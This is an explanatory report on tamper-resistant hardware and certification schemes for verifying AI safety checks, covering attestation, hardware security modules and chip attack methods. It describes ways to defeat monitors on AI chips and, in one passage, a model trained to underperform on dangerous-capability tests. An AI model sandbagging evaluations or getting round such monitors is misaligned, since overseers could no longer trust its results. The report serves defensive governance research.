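# Certifying tamper-resistant hardware for AI safety checks

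## What is tamper-resistant hardware, and why would AI safety checks need it?

Tamper-resistant hardware is computing equipment designed to stop anyone who holds it from reading the secrets inside or changing what it does. Most people own some, such as the chip on a bank card or the SIM in a phone. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* gives the further examples of pay-TV cards, printer cartridges and the modules in vending machines that sell codes for prepaid electricity meters. Someone other than the holder relies on each of these devices. For example, a pay-TV company has to leave its card in the home of a subscriber who may want to copy it.

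Several research groups now propose putting AI developers in the subscriber's position for safety checks. A safety check here means any test, monitor or limit that someone applies to an AI system, such as an evaluation before release, a filter on a model's output, or a cap on the computing power used in training. Developers mostly run these checks on machines they control, and whoever controls a computer can normally change what it runs and what it reports. An outsider who receives a test score therefore cannot tell whether the developer ran the model it named, ran it on every question, or made up the score.

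An evaluator can ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the test on its own computers. Developers rarely agree, because most of their spending went into producing the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret. The evaluator can instead send its questions to the developer's online service, but the developer can then see them, and only promises and contracts keep them out of the next round of training.

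The difficulty is worse between states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that major powers will hesitate to restrain their own AI work without credible assurance that rivals are doing the same, and that an inspector they all trust would be extremely hard to find. They want hardware to provide that assurance instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with outside audits of AI companies, has a similar aim. Its "high-tech pathway" calls for new information-sharing infrastructure that reduces how much anyone must trust any single party.

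### Evidence, resistance and response

Three terms recur throughout the subject. Tamper evidence means that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, asks for an irreversible physical change that a later audit can observe. The simplest case is a security seal, which Smith notes is often easy to defeat. Tamper resistance means that interference is difficult and costly. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, use the term for measures that make tampering too expensive for some attackers but not for all the relevant ones, so resistance is always a matter of degree. Tamper response is what a device does automatically when its sensors detect interference, which is usually to erase its keys. Thales' *Tamper Events*, the manual for a current product, lists halting the whole device as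 the response to an opened chassis.

The term "tamper-proof" also appears, including in Petrie and colleagues' own proposal. Smith reports that the engineers who build such devices see it as an aspiration.

### Three families of device

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a sealed computer that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla proposed a black box to manage bank PINs. Banks had concluded that commercial operating systems would not keep PINs safe, especially from the banks' own staff. Anderson describes early HSMs as microcomputers in strong metal cases, with lid switches that cut power to the key memory when anyone opened them. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines an HSM as a device that safeguards and manages keys and carries out cryptographic processing.

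Security chips do a similar job in a single cheap component. They hide keys from whoever holds the chip, and are used in bank cards, passports and the trusted platform modules (TPMs) on computer circuit boards. O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in small, separate components, since a simple device is less likely to have hidden flaws. But such a chip depends on other components for information about its surroundings. A TPM, for instance, does not inspect the computer around it, so another component has to send it the readings.

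The third family is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's own operator. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes two relevant properties. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory so that neither the operating system nor the software that divides a cloud server among customers can read it, and the TEE keeps a cryptographic record of the code it has loaded. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia builds one into the H100, an AI accelerator used to train and run large models. HSMs and security chips are far too weak to run such models, so most schemes for proving a test result rely on TEEs, although researchers have published several attacks on current ones.

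### Keys, signatures and attestation

A cryptographic key is a long number. Digital signatures use a pair of keys, one private and one public. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. By signing a hash, a device can attest to a file of any size, including a model's weights, without disclosing the file.

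With secure boot, a machine checks its firmware for an approved signature before loading it, and stops if it finds none. That is enough for whoever approves the firmware, but an outsider needs a report of what actually started, so the machine measures its software as it loads. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the sequence in *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Start-up code in read-only memory takes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, before handing control to it. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system, and so on.

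Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what code it is running and in what configuration. In the processors that Trask and colleagues describe, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives its private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a signed statement vouching for the matching public key. Birkholz and colleagues call the machine the "attester", the manufacturer that vouches for it an "endorser", whoever checks the attestation the "verifier", and whoever acts on the outcome the "relying party". One organisation can hold several of these roles, which matters a good deal when that organisation is the AI developer.

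### One test, from start to finish

Suppose an outside evaluator wants proof that a specific model was run on a specific test, on a machine the developer controls. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for almost exactly this. The steps below follow that protocol and add a freshness check from Trask and colleagues.

1. The evaluator fixes the test code and the questions. Both sides know the public software image, meaning the operating system and tools, that the machine will load.
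2. The machine starts a fresh TEE from that image. The TEE generates a new key pair, and the processor signs a report containing the hashes of the software, the new public key and a random number (a nonce) that the evaluator has just sent.
3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's published keys and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The nonce shows that the report is not an old one. The developer makes the same checks on its own account.
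4. Each side encrypts its material so that only this TEE can open it. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test.
5. The TEE runs the test inside a sandbox, a walled-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
6. The TEE produces a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.

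Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It worked, but it was slow because Amazon's TEE had no GPU, and the test cost 5.80 dollars per 100,000 tokens (fragments of text), against 0.12 on an ordinary GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit, and the compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test where the GPU version scored 58.9%. They treat a test of the copy as a valid approximation of a test of the original. The hardware can sign a statement that the copy came from the original, but that does not guarantee that the two behave alike.

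In a test closer to a real AI safety check, Trask and colleagues ran unpublished prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. The test ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) spanning an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU. They put the loss of computing speed below 5%, citing an Nvidia engineering blog. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

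For the signed score to mean anything, several things must be true of the hardware and of the arrangements around it:

- The private key has never left the chip, and the manufacturer has kept safe the keys with which it vouches for its chips. Otherwise a forger can sign a report for a machine with no protection at all.
- The measurements cover every layer of software that could affect the result, and nobody can change a layer afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of a remote login left open, through which an administrator edits the code once the report has gone out.
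- The evaluator knows which software a given hash stands for. In practice this calls for reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file.
- The report is fresh, and the statement names the model and the test as well as the machine.
- Someone other than the developer can check the report.

The Gemini pilot met these only in part. Reviewers could not inspect all of the code, because removing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds of the operating system. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues' case for the security of TEEs assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer will not collude, and in the pilot the cloud company also owned the model under test. The evaluators knew about the uninspected code and accepted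 the set-up. The pilot is persuasive evidence that the system runs, but it would have given much less assurance to an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what hardware could verify, lists proof that a particular safety evaluation gave a particular result as one possible use. It rates the TEE technology behind that use as still needing research before it could serve governance on AI accelerators.

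Even sound hardware leaves some problems unsolved. A hash identifies the tested weights, but the developer could serve customers a different model. Schnabl and colleagues therefore add a stage in which users receive attested answers from the tested model. A developer might also train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Signing the score doesn't solve this problem, which Petrie and colleagues call very difficult and still open.

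### Keeping a secret and keeping watch

In these proposals, tamper-resistant hardware keeps keys secret, such as the key that signs test results or the one that decrypts a model's weights. It also keeps a safety monitor running unaltered, such as a small processor beside an AI chip that counts the chip's computations and enforces a limit.

A device can protect a key from a thief by destroying it, and the owner can usually load a new key into another device. But destroying a monitor may be what an attacker wants, if the AI chip then carries on computing unwatched. O'Gara and colleagues observe that information is generally easier to protect than functionality because a device can destroy it more easily. Petrie and colleagues therefore place their monitor between the AI chip and the outside world, and add an optional response that blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip to disable it too, although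 a false alarm would then destroy an expensive chip.

The two jobs depend on each other. Someone who copies an attestation key out of one chip can use it to sign false reports about machines that have no monitor. And if someone tampers with the meter that supplies a reading, the chip will sign the false reading even if its key is still secret.

### Who the attacker may be

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks that a device is meant to withstand. The least dangerous attacker is usually a remote intruder, who works over the network and has no physical access to the device. An insider is authorized to be in the room with it. Anderson describes a dishonest maintenance engineer who got bank managers to type their master keys into a laptop that recorded them.

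An AI developer that wanted to cheat would be a harder opponent than an outsider, because it would have its machines for years, could practise on spares, and would control the power supply, the cooling and the guards. Birkholz and colleagues say that, in many cases, the user or owner of an attesting device must be unable to extract or modify its keys. They also warn that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device on somebody else's. Much chip security was developed to protect users from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that monitoring AI chips makes the users possible attackers, and that the physical security of present trusted execution environments (TEEs) was not designed for an untrusted operator whom nobody inspects.

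The owner may be a state, or may be backed by one, with national laboratories and influence over suppliers. In 1991, IBM engineers sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson finds the scheme a bit dated because clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have.

An attacker's willingness to be caught matters as much as their budget. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a division of attackers into three groups: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and do not care who knows. Tamper evidence can deter the first two groups, provided that someone inspects the devices. It does not deter a government that has openly left an agreement, so the only remaining protections are tamper resistance and tamper response.

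### What a certificate is

An evaluator cannot judge a chip by looking at it, and few have the equipment to examine it closely, such as an electron microscope, so certification leaves the judgement to specialists. The device's maker, called the vendor or developer in certification documents (not to be confused with the AI developer), submits a product together with evidence about its design. A laboratory tests it against a published standard. A certification body, often a government agency, sets the rules for the laboratories, reviews their findings and issues the certificate. NIST Special Publication 800-140 contains one such set of rules for vendors, testing laboratories and the validation programme, and the programme may add, change or delete tests. The user reads the certificate and decides what to entrust to the device.

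A security certificate is therefore a statement that a laboratory examined a specific product and found that it met specific requirements. The certificate covers the exact product, version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated, called the target of evaluation, and it is relative to a threat model.

A bank that buys a hardware security module (HSM) both owns the device and relies on its certificate, and it wants the device to work. With a bank card, the bank relies on the certificate but the customer holds the chip. AI safety checks are like the bank card case, because the evaluator relies on the certificate while the developer holds the hardware. But this hardware is the size of a server, and the developer may be able to afford a laboratory to attack it. The evaluator therefore has to find out whether the certificate's threat model included the owner. If the certifying laboratory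 considered only remote intruders, the certificate gives no reason to believe that the developer did not tamper with the machine.

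## How do devices detect tampering and protect their secrets?

The IBM 4758 is a hardware security module (HSM) that went on sale in 1997, and its designers published far more about it than is usual in the industry. It is a card that plugs into an ordinary server and holds a processor, cryptographic circuits and a small memory for keys. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that it earned the first certificate at level 4, the top level of FIPS 140-1, then the US government standard for such modules. Ross Anderson and his students attacked it between 2000 and 2005. According to *Tamper Resistance*, they never found a way through the hardware but did find flaws in its banking software that leaked keys.

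The designers of the 4758 assumed that the user might be the attacker. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, explain that they did not rely on tamper evidence because they feared a skilled attacker could open a card, change it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. An owner who had done this would also be unlikely to report it. They doubted that any casing practical for a commercial product would keep out a dedicated attacker, so the 4758's casing only has to make entry difficult enough that an attacker sets off the alarm while breaking in.

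### From the casing to the key memory

The outer layer is potting, a filling that sets solid around the package. The mesh beneath it is made of several flexible sheets carrying a grid of conducting lines. IBM wrapped these sheets around the electronics like gift paper and ran the cable out through the folds, because an ordinary connector would have needed a hole. A monitoring circuit checks the lines for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, and for contact between one sheet and the next.

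The lines are chemically very similar to the potting rather than metal, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly remove the potting without damaging them. IBM had learned to avoid metal from an earlier prototype, in which slow erosion could expose the fine wire wound through epoxy resin without breaking it. Anderson reports that as late as 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed the live chip inside a commercial password token, the Vasco Digipass 270, showing that a competent laboratory can get past wires in epoxy.

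A metal shield and a filter on the power supply reduce the electromagnetic and power signals that could reveal a key. Smith and Weingart put the shield around the whole package. Anderson puts it inside the mesh, so an attacker would have to break the mesh before cutting a slot in the shield to serve as an antenna.

The keys sit in static RAM, a type of memory that holds its contents only while it has power. A battery supplies both this memory and the monitoring circuit whenever the server is off. If someone drills into the card, the following happens:

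1. The drill breaks a line in the mesh or joins two together, and the monitoring circuit registers the change.
2. The circuit connects the key memory's power supply to ground. It also isolates the memory's data and control lines, because current leaking back through them could keep the contents alive.
3. The memory loses the keys. The main processor has no part in this, so the erasure works even if the attack has already crashed it.
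4. The circuit holds the rest of the card in reset. Encrypted files in the card's permanent memory survive, but the keys to them are gone.

Most of the other sensors help ensure that step 3 works. *Tamper Resistance* explains that static RAM can keep its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The 4758 therefore erases its keys when the temperature falls below a preset limit, before the memory is cold enough to retain them. Ionising radiation can also make data persist in memory, so the card has a radiation sensor too. Storing the same data for years has a similar effect. In one module that had held the same master keys for some years, about 90% of the relevant bits reappeared when the power returned. To counter this, the 4758's software periodically inverts the stored bits.

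Other sensors guard against attempts to make the processor malfunction. The card stops when the supply voltage is too low and treats an excessive voltage as tampering. It generates its own internal clock signals, so an attacker cannot speed up, slow down or skip them from outside. The card stops if its temperature exceeds the operating limit and erases itself if the temperature exceeds the storage limit.

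An erased card may simply have got too cold in a warehouse, or an attacker may have emptied and rebuilt it. Smith and Weingart consider it basically impossible to tell these cases apart, because an attacker can inspect every part of a card that has no secrets left. They designed a way to revive a card under a new certificate that would record the revival, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it.

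### Later modules with batteries

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) examines a later IBM module, the 4765. This module uses the same principle, with an envelope made by Gore. The lines run in four layers with no visible gaps and are at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout differs from device to device, so an attacker who has mapped one envelope cannot simply reuse the map on another. Additional sensors, such as light sensors, monitor the inside of the case.

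Immler and colleagues also examined HP's Atalla module, which is much simpler. Two covers press against the circuit board, and prying them apart opens electrical contacts. The mesh in the covers is a single loop with lines 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, and ten batteries keep the monitoring running. Versions of the module met FIPS 140-2 level 3 and level 4, and the only difference they could see was that the level 4 version also reacts to extreme temperatures. Devices with either a fine or a coarse mesh can therefore be certified at level 4.

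In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on sale as of April 2025 with the top FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of these devices, but thought a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that they found difficult to estimate. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, which makes the cost even harder for outsiders to estimate.

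### Enclosures that need no battery

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, produces a number from small manufacturing variations that nobody can deliberately reproduce. If the casing is the PUF, the number can serve as a key, and damaging the casing changes the key. The device stores no readable key while it is off, so the key needs no battery-powered protection during that time.

In 2018 Immler and several co-authors presented B-TREPID, an envelope of this kind. *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), by co-author Hiller, gives measurements for 50 foils. The useful variation had a standard deviation of 6.25 femtofarads, against 0.19 for the noise (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad, the unit of capacitance). B-TREPID needed a special manufacturing process, and a 2019 design by Immler and colleagues replaces the envelope with a rigid cover made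 from ordinary flexible circuit board.

In that cover, 16 transmitting electrodes cross 16 receiving ones. Each of the 256 crossings has a slightly different capacitance, or ability to store charge. The circuit compares neighbouring crossings, which removes variations common to the whole cover and leaves 128 differences. At the factory, the device measures these differences, derives a key from them, encrypts its sensitive data and discards the key. It keeps only "helper data" to correct small errors in later measurements. Each time it starts, it checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits, measures the differences again and reconstructs the key. While the device is running, the same electrodes act as an alarm.

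The strength of the key depends on how widely the capacitances vary compared with the smallest difference the circuit can measure. For a bell-shaped spread with standard deviation σ and a measurement step Δ, the uncertainty is log₂(σ√(2πe)/Δ) bits. If σ is 7.7 femtofarads and Δ is 1 femtofarad, each crossing provides 5 bits. Taking differences widens the spread by a factor of √2 and adds half a bit, so 128 differences yield a theoretical 704 bits. Real measurements are noisy and drift with temperature, so Immler and colleagues use coarser steps and count 3.46 bits per difference in the worst case.

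The cover is designed to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more. Such a hole always cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. That spoils 23 differences, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, with one counted in both. At 3.46 bits per difference, an attacker would have to guess at least about 80 bits, which means some 2⁸⁰ possibilities.

The team measured 115 covers and attacked several by drilling, with the following results:

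- Without repairs, a single 0.3 mm hole made the key unrecoverable, and the check for broken electrodes would also have caught it. The team had to switch that check off to continue.
- After a 5 mm hole and a repair of the cut electrodes, 18 differences were still wrong, equal to about 62 bits. The team had made the attack easier by repairing the inner layer before fitting the cover.
- After a 0.3 mm hole and a repair, only 8 differences were wrong. The team concede that a computer could search for these, provided the attacker could read the other measurements through so small a hole. They knew of no way to do that.
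- X-ray images in two and three dimensions showed the mesh but nothing about the values of the key.
- Between −20 and +60 °C, tested on three covers, the coarser steps absorbed the drift. IBM specifies the 4765 for operation between +10 and +35 °C only.
- Accelerated ageing in heat and humidity left most values close to the originals. The exceptions were in flaps that the team had not fixed down.

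A second measurement, of absolute capacitance, would have triggered the alarm after both repairs. These are good results against drills and hand repairs, but the team lacked the tools to try patching one cover with pieces cut from another. They also left out the potting that a finished product would have. They claim protection comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, one level below the 4758's.

The error correction is also a weakness. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) notes that the enclosure has to be sensitive to an attack and yet tolerate changes in its surroundings. An attacker can use the margin designers leave for temperature to hide damage. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the temperature of the original factory measurement, where natural drift uses up none of the margin.

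O'Gara and colleagues suggest using PUF enclosures to avoid batteries in hardware that verifies AI development. Petrie and Aarne see several difficulties with this. Deriving the key may take seconds, while continuous sensing can respond in closer to milliseconds, so a running device still needs an ordinary alarm. The device must also read the key to use it, and an attacker who reaches the right wires at that moment can read it too.

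Two newer ideas change the sensor. Götte and Scheuermann proposed an "inertial HSM" in 2021, in which the mesh keeps moving so that an attacker has no stationary surface to work on. Radio sensing replaces the mesh with a signal sent from a transmitter inside the case. An intruding object changes how the signal travels to the receiver. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) applies this to whole computers. Petrie and Aarne point out that the detection tests on one radio prototype used only metallic probes, so they gave no evidence about plastic or glass tools.

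### Protection inside a single chip

A bank card has no room for potting, a wrapped mesh or a battery. All its defences must fit on a chip of at most about 25 square millimetres, and they work only while a reader supplies power. An attacker can read a chip without being able to make one, so the price of chipmaking machinery doesn't protect a card's secrets. A salesman who pitched smartcards to Anderson in 1986 had argued that they were secure because this machinery cost 20 million dollars.

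Specialists classify attacks on chips by how far the attacker has to open the chip. Non-invasive attacks leave the chip untouched. Semi-invasive attacks remove the packaging but not the thin glass layer that protects the circuit. Invasive attacks go through that layer to the wiring.

Attackers can measure a chip's power consumption non-invasively. Different operations draw different amounts of current, and in 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to work out keys from these differences. *Tamper Resistance* reports that every smartcard then on the market was highly vulnerable, and that the industry lost a couple of years developing countermeasures. One countermeasure is masking, in which the chip combines each secret value with a fresh random number before calculating with it, so that the current no longer depends directly on the secret. Designers can address timing leaks by making an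 operation take the same time whatever the key.

An attacker can also disturb the supply voltage or the clock from outside. Petrie and Aarne note that on an unprotected device, a well-timed voltage glitch can make secure boot accept unapproved firmware. Chips therefore carry detectors for abnormal voltage and clock speed, and many generate their own clock.

Light does similar damage with more precision, because it makes transistors conduct. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson used cheap equipment, a photographer's flashgun mounted on a microscope, to cause errors in chosen transistors in a semi-invasive attack. Attackers have since moved to lasers, which they aim through the back of the chip, where no metal blocks the beam. The technique worked on chips with features as small as 28 nanometres, while most smartcards of 2019 had features of about 90 nanometres. Light detectors can catch some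 of these attacks. Chips can also catch the resulting errors through redundant computation, by calculating twice and comparing the results or by checking a signature before releasing it. The check is essential for RSA, a widely used signature method, because one faulty signature can be enough to work out the private key.

In 1995 the chipmaker STM introduced a shield against invasive attacks, a sensor line that zigzags across the top of the chip. If the line has a break or a short circuit at power-up, the chip overwrites its keys. The shield resembles the mesh of the 4758, but nothing monitors it while the chip is off. Anderson calls an attack on an unpowered shield "straightforward" for someone with a focused ion beam workstation, a machine that cuts and lays down wiring with a precision of tens of nanometres. These machines are common in university laboratories, and Anderson wrote in 2020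 that renting one cost about a hundred dollars an hour. Some chipmakers use several sensor lines that carry real signals, so an attacker has to repair any line they cut. Hard coatings also force the attacker to work slowly.

Memory encryption matters more now that attackers can read the memory directly. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Skorobogatov and Chris Woods used an electron microscope to read the permanent memory of security chips. The method can recover the 256K in a typical smartcard with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits. If the chip encrypts its memory, the attacker also has to find the key and work out the encryption scheme. Some chips derive that key from a PUF in the silicon, so the attacker has to capture the key while the chip is using it. A PUF in the silicon, unlike one in a casing, does not detect damage to other parts of the device.

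The brute-force approach is to copy the entire circuit. According to Anderson, reverse-engineering firms in China charged 30 cents a gate (a basic logic element) in 2020, or about 30,000 dollars for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. The attacker can then search for weaknesses in a simulation of the circuit, and for further cards of the same type the main remaining cost is reading out each card's memory. The delay can be a bigger obstacle than the price. Rival manufacturers needed several years and millions of dollars to overcome the chips that Sony used to control accessories for its PlayStation 2, launched in 2000.

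A developer that owns thousands of identical chips could spend the 30,000 dollars once and use the simulation against all of them. Giving each chip its own key limits the gain, because the developer must still extract each key separately.

### When one defence weakens another

The 4758's erasure works only if the memory is warm enough, so the card needs a temperature sensor. But the hold of an aircraft can fall to −40 °C, which can set off the sensor during shipping. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers responded with priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. A less sensitive sensor would make the card easier to ship, but also easier to attack by freezing. Smartcards have a similar problem, because cheap readers produce such an erratic clock at power-up that a strict detector would keep shutting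 the card down. Yet a device can't wait until an attack has plainly succeeded, because by then the keys may be gone.

Replacing a battery gives an engineer with tools access to the device. By about 2000, the better modules kept the battery outside the sealed core so that an engineer could change it without reaching the keys. In less well separated designs, a dishonest engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next, and the guard assigned to watch rarely understood the work. Honest mistakes can also cause trouble, because removing a 4758's battery incorrectly erases the device.

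If the battery runs flat, the device loses its keys, and from then on nobody can vouch for what happened inside the case. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the tiny current available from a battery also makes sensitive measurement difficult, so a monitoring circuit that can run for years will tend to be crude. They favour PUF enclosures for this reason, though they grant that a battery allows instant detection and response.

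Finally, the response has to be faster than the attack, and its speed depends partly on components not designed for security. How long static RAM retains data without power varies unpredictably, even within one manufacturer's product line. Anderson warns that a module can pass a test with one batch of memory chips and fail it with the same make bought a year later. PUF enclosures have the same problem, since a running device holds decrypted secrets in ordinary memory. If an attacker cuts the power and breaks in at the same moment, the device must have enough energy stored inside the case to finish erasing those secrets.

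## What do the certification schemes test?

IBM's 4765 and HP's Atalla module both reached level 4 of the US standard FIPS 140-2, although HP's has a much coarser mesh. Both could pass because FIPS 140 laboratories check that a module has the required defences and that they work, but don't estimate what it would cost to defeat them. The payment card industry's scheme sets a minimum cost for defeating them. Common Criteria, an international scheme, requires the vendor to declare which threats the product should withstand.

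### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the current US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign. NIST runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and accredited independent laboratories do the testing. US federal agencies must use certified modules wherever they need cryptography. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) treats data encrypted by an uncertified module as unencrypted.

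The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which has four levels and covers 11 areas. Physical security is one area, and others include software security and how operators prove who they are. atsec (2019), a company that tests modules, tabulates the physical requirements, which build up roughly as follows:

- Level 1 asks for ordinary production-grade components and no special defence against someone who opens the case.
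- Level 2 adds tamper evidence. The casing or coating must be opaque, and attempts to get inside must leave marks on it or on its seals.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure or hard potting. If the module has a removable cover or a door, opening it must erase any unencrypted keys. The module must also react to abnormal temperatures and voltages, or else pass tests showing that they do not compromise it.
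- Level 4 requires sensors all around a module made of several chips, so that breaking in from any direction erases the keys. A single chip can instead have a hard coating that is likely to ruin the chip if someone removes it. The module must react to abnormal temperatures and voltages, and it needs protection against fault injection.

The laboratory works through a list of assertions taken word for word from the standard. For each one, the test rules specify what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. For example, if the assertion is that opening a cover erases the keys, the vendor documents the switch and the erasure circuit, and the tester opens the cover and checks that the keys are gone. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate. To shorten the queue, they also issue interim certificates, for which they rely more on the laboratory's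 checks and less on their own.

This is conformance testing, and the laboratory has finished once it has dealt with every assertion. In an open-ended attack, a team starts from a goal, such as extracting a key, and may exploit any weakness it finds, including one that nobody thought of when writing the standard. Conformance testing is more consistent, because the result of an open-ended attack depends heavily on who carries it out and how long they have. Before the programme began in 1995, government offices had no common requirements, and each had to assess encryption products for itself.

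The tools NIST suggests to testing laboratories for physical tests include craft knives, dentist's picks, a rotary tool, a hammer, chisels, a heat gun, spray coolant, an oscilloscope and a temperature chamber. Laboratories may choose other tools, but the list includes nothing like the focused ion beam workstations and lasers that specialists use against chips. A level 4 certificate is therefore good evidence that a module has an alarm on every side and that the alarm works against workshop tools, but much weaker evidence that the module would withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

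A level 3 or 4 rating alone does not establish that a laboratory measured side channels such as the module's power use or electromagnetic emissions. ISO/IEC (2024), the international standard for measuring side channels, applies to levels 3 and 4, and its tests take place at the module's outer boundary. But NIST can substitute its own list of approved measurements, and it did so for the US programme in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). The purchaser has to look for side-channel measurements in the module's security policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate.

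### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

Many modules still in service have certificates under the older FIPS 140-2. As of April 2026, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could put these modules into new systems. NIST planned to move the certificates to a "historical" list after that date. Agencies may keep using modules on this list in existing systems, and NIST advised them to do so until replacements became available. A historical certificate differs from a revoked one, which a vendor may no longer cite as proof of compliance.

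The retirement complicates the count of level 4 devices, which Petrie and Aarne put at four in April 2025. Any of the four with only a FIPS 140-2 certificate would no longer qualify for new federal systems, although its casing would be as strong as before. Replacements take time to certify. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 has 181 entries, and the 172 that it names are all for FIPS 140-3, including hardware security modules (HSMs) from IBM, Entrust, Thales and Utimaco. The list does not give a level for most of them, so the number of modules that now hold level 4 is uncertain. It is probably a very small share of the programme's more than 1,000 active certificates.

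### Payment HSMs

HSMs that handle card payments may also need approval from the card industry. Laboratories check these HSMs against the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS HSM Modular Security Requirements* (2021), which requires a device to stop working at once and erase its sensitive data beyond recovery if someone penetrates the casing.

The rules also specify how difficult it must be to defeat this alarm. The laboratory scores an attack for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. The total must be at least 26 points, including at least 13 for exploitation, which means repeating the attack on another device. Extracting a payment key by penetrating the device must score at least 35, including at least 15 for exploitation. A design therefore fails if an attack is too easy to repeat, even if it was hard to carry out the first time.

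The rules also cover side channels. It must not be feasible to recover PINs, account data or payment keys from power use, timing or other emissions. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledges that enough time and effort can defeat almost any physical barrier. It calls the evaluation of physical security "very much a value judgment" and aims to make fraud rarer and less damaging at an acceptable manufacturing cost.

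The PCI council does not offer its rules as a standard for general-purpose HSMs. If a device has both a PCI mode and another mode, the two must not share secret keys, and the device must show which mode it is in. The same casing would help protect a key that signs AI test results, but PCI approval would not cover that key's use because it is not a payment key.

Approval can also depend on where the device operates. On the application form, the vendor must state whether the HSM is only for use in a "controlled environment", as another standard, ISO 13491-2, defines it. If so, the approval is valid only in such an environment or a more secure one. An AI developer under inspection would be responsible for securing the room, even though the developer is the party that might tamper with the device.

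Unlike FIPS 140-3, PCI requires the vendor to inspect its firmware for hidden functions, prevent anyone from substituting components during assembly, and protect finished devices in storage. Laboratories check the paperwork and look for evidence that the vendor follows these procedures, and the card companies may inspect the factory. The HSM approval covers the device only until it reaches the place where it will first operate, after which the financial institution is responsible for it under other rules.

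The 2021 edition added rules for HSMs that a cloud company runs for several customers. This is the closest that payment certification comes to an AI safety check, because the customer relies on hardware that somebody else holds. Any operation with a customer's key needs a request or approval from the key's owner that the HSM can verify cryptographically. Customers must also be able to keep their own external log and approve updates that may affect how the service operates. The service must provide a verifiable identifier that includes the hardware and firmware versions, so customers can compare them with the approved ones. The part that processes keys must still reach 35 points. The surrounding system that divides the service among customers can either meet a lower threshold of 26 points or rely on a controlled environment. In both cases, any keys it uses to route customers' connections need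 the 26-point protection.

### Common Criteria and the EUCC

Common Criteria applies to almost any kind of security product, from smartcards to operating systems. No single list of defences could suit them all, so each evaluation begins with a security target, a document in which the vendor defines the target of evaluation, the threats it should resist, the security functions it provides and the assumptions about its surroundings. The laboratory then examines the design and tests the functions, and at most assurance levels it also tries to break the product.

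The vendor can use the assumptions to exclude a threat. For example, a security target for an operating system usually assumes that someone protects the computer from physical attack, so the product can receive its certificate without being tested against such attacks. To limit this freedom, industry groups and governments write protection profiles, which are standard sets of threats, assumptions and requirements for one type of product. Two HSMs evaluated against the same profile are much easier to compare than two evaluated against security targets that their vendors devised themselves.

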